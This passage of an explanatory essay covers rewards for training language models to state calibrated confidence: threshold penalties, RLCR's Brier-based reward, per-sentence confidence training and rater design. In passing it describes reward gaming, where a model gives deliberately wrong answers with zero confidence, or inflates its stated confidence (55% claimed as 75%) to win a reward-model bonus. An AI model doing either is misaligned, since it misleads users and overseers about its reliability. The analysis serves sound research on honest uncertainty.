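Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3. The first row shows ordinary grading. The other rows assume a test that accepts coarser answers and gives extra credit for detail. Without that extra credit, "the eighteenth century" would score highest at every threshold.

Some school and university entrance exams have used penalties for wrong answers, including India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues stress that the instructions must state the confidence threshold for answering. Otherwise, a bold model will do best under some penalties and a cautious one under others, with no agreement on which is better. When the threshold is stated, one model can do best at every threshold by adjusting how much it says. They also want to add these penalties to popular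 tests, such as SWE-bench for programming, because developers have mostly ignored separate tests for invented facts.

A single threshold tests only whether confidence is above or below it. A model that is 76 per cent sure and one that is 99 per cent sure should both answer when the threshold is 0.75. Using every threshold from 0 to 1 solves this. Multiply the points at each threshold by 1 − t, so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one costs t, and suppose that a model with confidence q answers whenever t is below q. Its average over all thresholds is

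- q − q²/2 if the answer is right
- −q²/2 if the answer is wrong

Doubling these gives 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which are the Brier penalties with one point added for a right answer. Researchers at MIT had already proposed this same formula as a training reward.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model reasons about a question, answers it, considers how uncertain the answer is and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. A program checks the answer and gives a reward of

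c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 loses 0.81, while the same answer with a confidence of 0.1 loses only 0.01. Needless doubt also costs something: a right answer earns 0.99 with a confidence of 0.9 but 0.19 with a confidence of 0.1.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the model earns the highest expected reward, p², by stating a confidence of p. It therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true probability.

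Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating zero confidence in it. Replacing the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one would bring this problem back, because an honest answer with a 50 per cent chance of being right would earn about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn zero.

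Damani and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 20,000 questions that each required facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had too little evidence. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other sets of questions. Calibration error is in percentage points.

| Model | Right, similar questions | Calibration error | Right, other questions | Calibration error |
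|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7 per cent | 53 | 53.3 per cent | 40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0 per cent | 37 | 53.9 per cent | 46 |
| The same, with a separate model to judge confidence | 63.0 per cent | 7 | 53.9 per cent | 24 |
| RLCR | 62.1 per cent | 3 | 56.2 per cent | 21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on similar questions, with hardly any loss of accuracy. This matches MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, which reports reductions of up to 90 per cent. On the other questions, the error was less than half that of the model trained only for right answers, but at 21 points it was still too large for a user to take a stated confidence of 80 per cent literally.

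The reward mattered more than the instruction to think about uncertainty. When the researchers had the ordinary model analyse its uncertainty, its error on similar questions fell only from 37 to 34 points. The RLCR model's error was 9 points even without this analysis, and its replies were less than half as long.

Results in mathematics were similar but weaker: the error fell from 26 to 10 points, and accuracy barely changed. A version that first learned from 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis was slightly better calibrated, but it got only 43.8 per cent of questions right on other subjects, compared with 47.8 per cent before any training. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), keeps the Brier-based reward and also uses the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning.

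### Confidence in each sentence

RLCR attaches one number to one short answer, which is of limited use for a biography. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models to state a confidence for every sentence. The method works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to a question, with a confidence after each sentence.
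2. A program estimates the model's underlying confidence in each sentence from how consistently its other answers support it.
3. It calculates the share of sentences in which the stated confidence is close to this estimate.
4. The model predicts that share for its own answer.
5. Answers with a better-than-average match get a stronger training signal, which grows further if the model's prediction was accurate.

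The reward also depends on correctness, calibration against the truth, and format. The researchers trained on 2,000 trivia questions and tested on ten sets of tasks, including mathematics. The table shows how well stated confidence matched consistency, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Before | Without step 5's bonus for prediction | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
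| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

The headline improvement of "up to 63%" over standard training is for Qwen, while Llama improved by 9%. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 with special prompts, so small models can learn to report their own consistency better than much larger ones.

This reward would still support a confident but wrong date if every sample gave it, as with Harold Urey's birth year. The bonus improved Qwen's Brier score, which compares a model's consistency with its accuracy, from 0.26 to 0.19, but worsened Llama's from 0.20 to 0.26.

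A second model then turned the numbers into hedges suited to the reader. Human judges preferred these hedges to those from an earlier method in at least 95 per cent of comparisons, whether they were judging naturalness, variety, helpfulness or fit. Both methods expressed doubt, so the comparison doesn't show whether users would prefer either to a plain, confident answer.

### The price of one more claim

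Giving a long answer a single verdict loses most of the useful information. If a biography contains 20 independent claims, each with a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only 36 per cent. In their theory, Kalai and colleagues treat an answer containing any falsehood as an error, though they acknowledge that it would be natural to count the falsehoods.

Scoring each claim with the RLCR reward and adding up the results creates another problem, because it discourages false confidence but rewards the model for adding honestly labelled guesses. A claim labelled with its true probability p earns p² on average, which is never negative. Adding "born on 14 March, 10 per cent" to the engraver's biography would therefore raise the total by 0.01 on average.

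A fixed penalty for each claim would discourage these guesses. With a penalty of 0.25, including a claim raises the expected score only if p² is more than 0.25, so the claim must be more than 50 per cent likely to be correct. Including the birthday would lower the expected score by 0.24 points, while including the year would raise it by about 0.05. A developer could set a higher penalty for medical advice than for brainstorming. Averaging the scores would also discourage weak claims, but it would encourage very short answers containing only safe claims.

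Any such reward also needs to measure usefulness. Because p² rises with certainty, "the eighteenth century" scores 0.96 and "1743" only 0.30 if a checker accepts both. The credit for narrowing down the possibilities, discussed earlier for coarser answers, would have to offset the vaguer answer's advantage.

### Questions that never get an outcome

Proper scores need a known outcome, and questions about the engraver's birthday or the causes of a war will never have one. A developer can train on questions with known answers and hope that the habit carries over to the rest, but RLCR's 21-point error on unfamiliar questions shows that it can carry over poorly even to other questions with known answers.

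If a labeller's approval replaces the missing outcome, the model learns to predict approval rather than correctness, because a proper score rewards an accurate probability of whatever the grader checks. If labellers would accept "14 March 1743" as correct 60 per cent of the time, the model would score best by stating 60 per cent confidence, even though the date has a 10 per cent chance of being right.

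### When a taste for confidence comes back in

Developers would probably combine a proper score with a reward model. Suppose the reward model adds up to b points for sounding confident, in proportion to q. The model then gets the most reward when

q = p + b/2

With a bonus of 0.4, a model whose confidence is 55 per cent maximises its expected reward by claiming 75 per cent. The combined reward is no longer proper, although one of its parts still is. Removing the stated confidence before the reward model scores the answer, as Leng and colleagues do, would prevent this when the confidence is a separate number. It can't when the confidence is expressed as a hedge within the sentence, which is what most users read.

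Even without a bonus, the Brier score penalises small exaggerations only lightly. Stating 65 per cent when the true probability is 55 adds 0.01 to the expected penalty, which a modest preference for confidence elsewhere in training can easily outweigh.

A well-calibrated assistant also doesn't automatically win users from a confident rival. Its advantage appears only over many answers (luck hid it for 90 nights in the first road-salting game), and most people don't keep a record. Public tests with stated thresholds could provide that record. They would help most if companies competed on the results as they now compete on accuracy.

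### What raters would need

Preference data could partly substitute for a proper scoring rule if raters knew more when they chose between answers. How much checking would it take to overcome a preference for exact answers?

Suppose 60 per cent of raters choose "14 March 1743" over "the 1740s" when they can't check either answer. Raters who learn the truth choose the date when it is right, which is 10 per cent of the time, and the decade otherwise. The last column uses the ideal training formula from earlier, with β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives the two answers equally often.

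| Comparisons in which raters learn the truth | Raters who choose the exact date | Exact dates after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 per cent | 98 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 55 per cent | 88 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 45 per cent | 12 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 35 per cent | 0.2 per cent |

Raters wouldn't have to check everything, because once most of them favour the decade, the strong optimisation that turned a mild preference for detail into a habit pushes the model away from unsupported detail. If 80 per cent of raters preferred the exact date at first, they would need to learn the truth in about 43 per cent of comparisons to reach the same balance. These figures are calculated rather than observed. The training studies described here used reference answers or the model's own consistency, so they don't test whether better-equipped raters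 would have this effect.

Links to sources probably wouldn't be enough, since most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never clicked on one. A rating tool could show the relevant passage beside each date or figure. It should also let raters mark a detail as supported, contradicted or not found. If the only options are "right" and "wrong", a rater who finds no record of the engraver's birthday can't mark the date as unsupported.

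For some questions, raters can wait for the outcome. A developer could save an assistant's estimate for a roof repair, ask the user for the final bill, and apply the interval score. If the bill came to £600, the single figure of £1,760 would score 23,200 and the 90 per cent range of £400 to £3,000 would score 2,600. The developer would need to ask a random sample of users, because those who report back on their own may mostly be people whose bills were unexpectedly high. Training on their bills alone would push estimates too high, much as complaints about unexpected rain may have pushed forecast chances of rain too high.

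The reward model also needs the evidence. If its input contains only the question and the two answers, it may learn to penalise exact dates in general, including Einstein's birthday as well as the engraver's. If the input also includes the parish register entry and the warning that it may refer to someone else, the model could learn to accept an exact date only when a source supports it.
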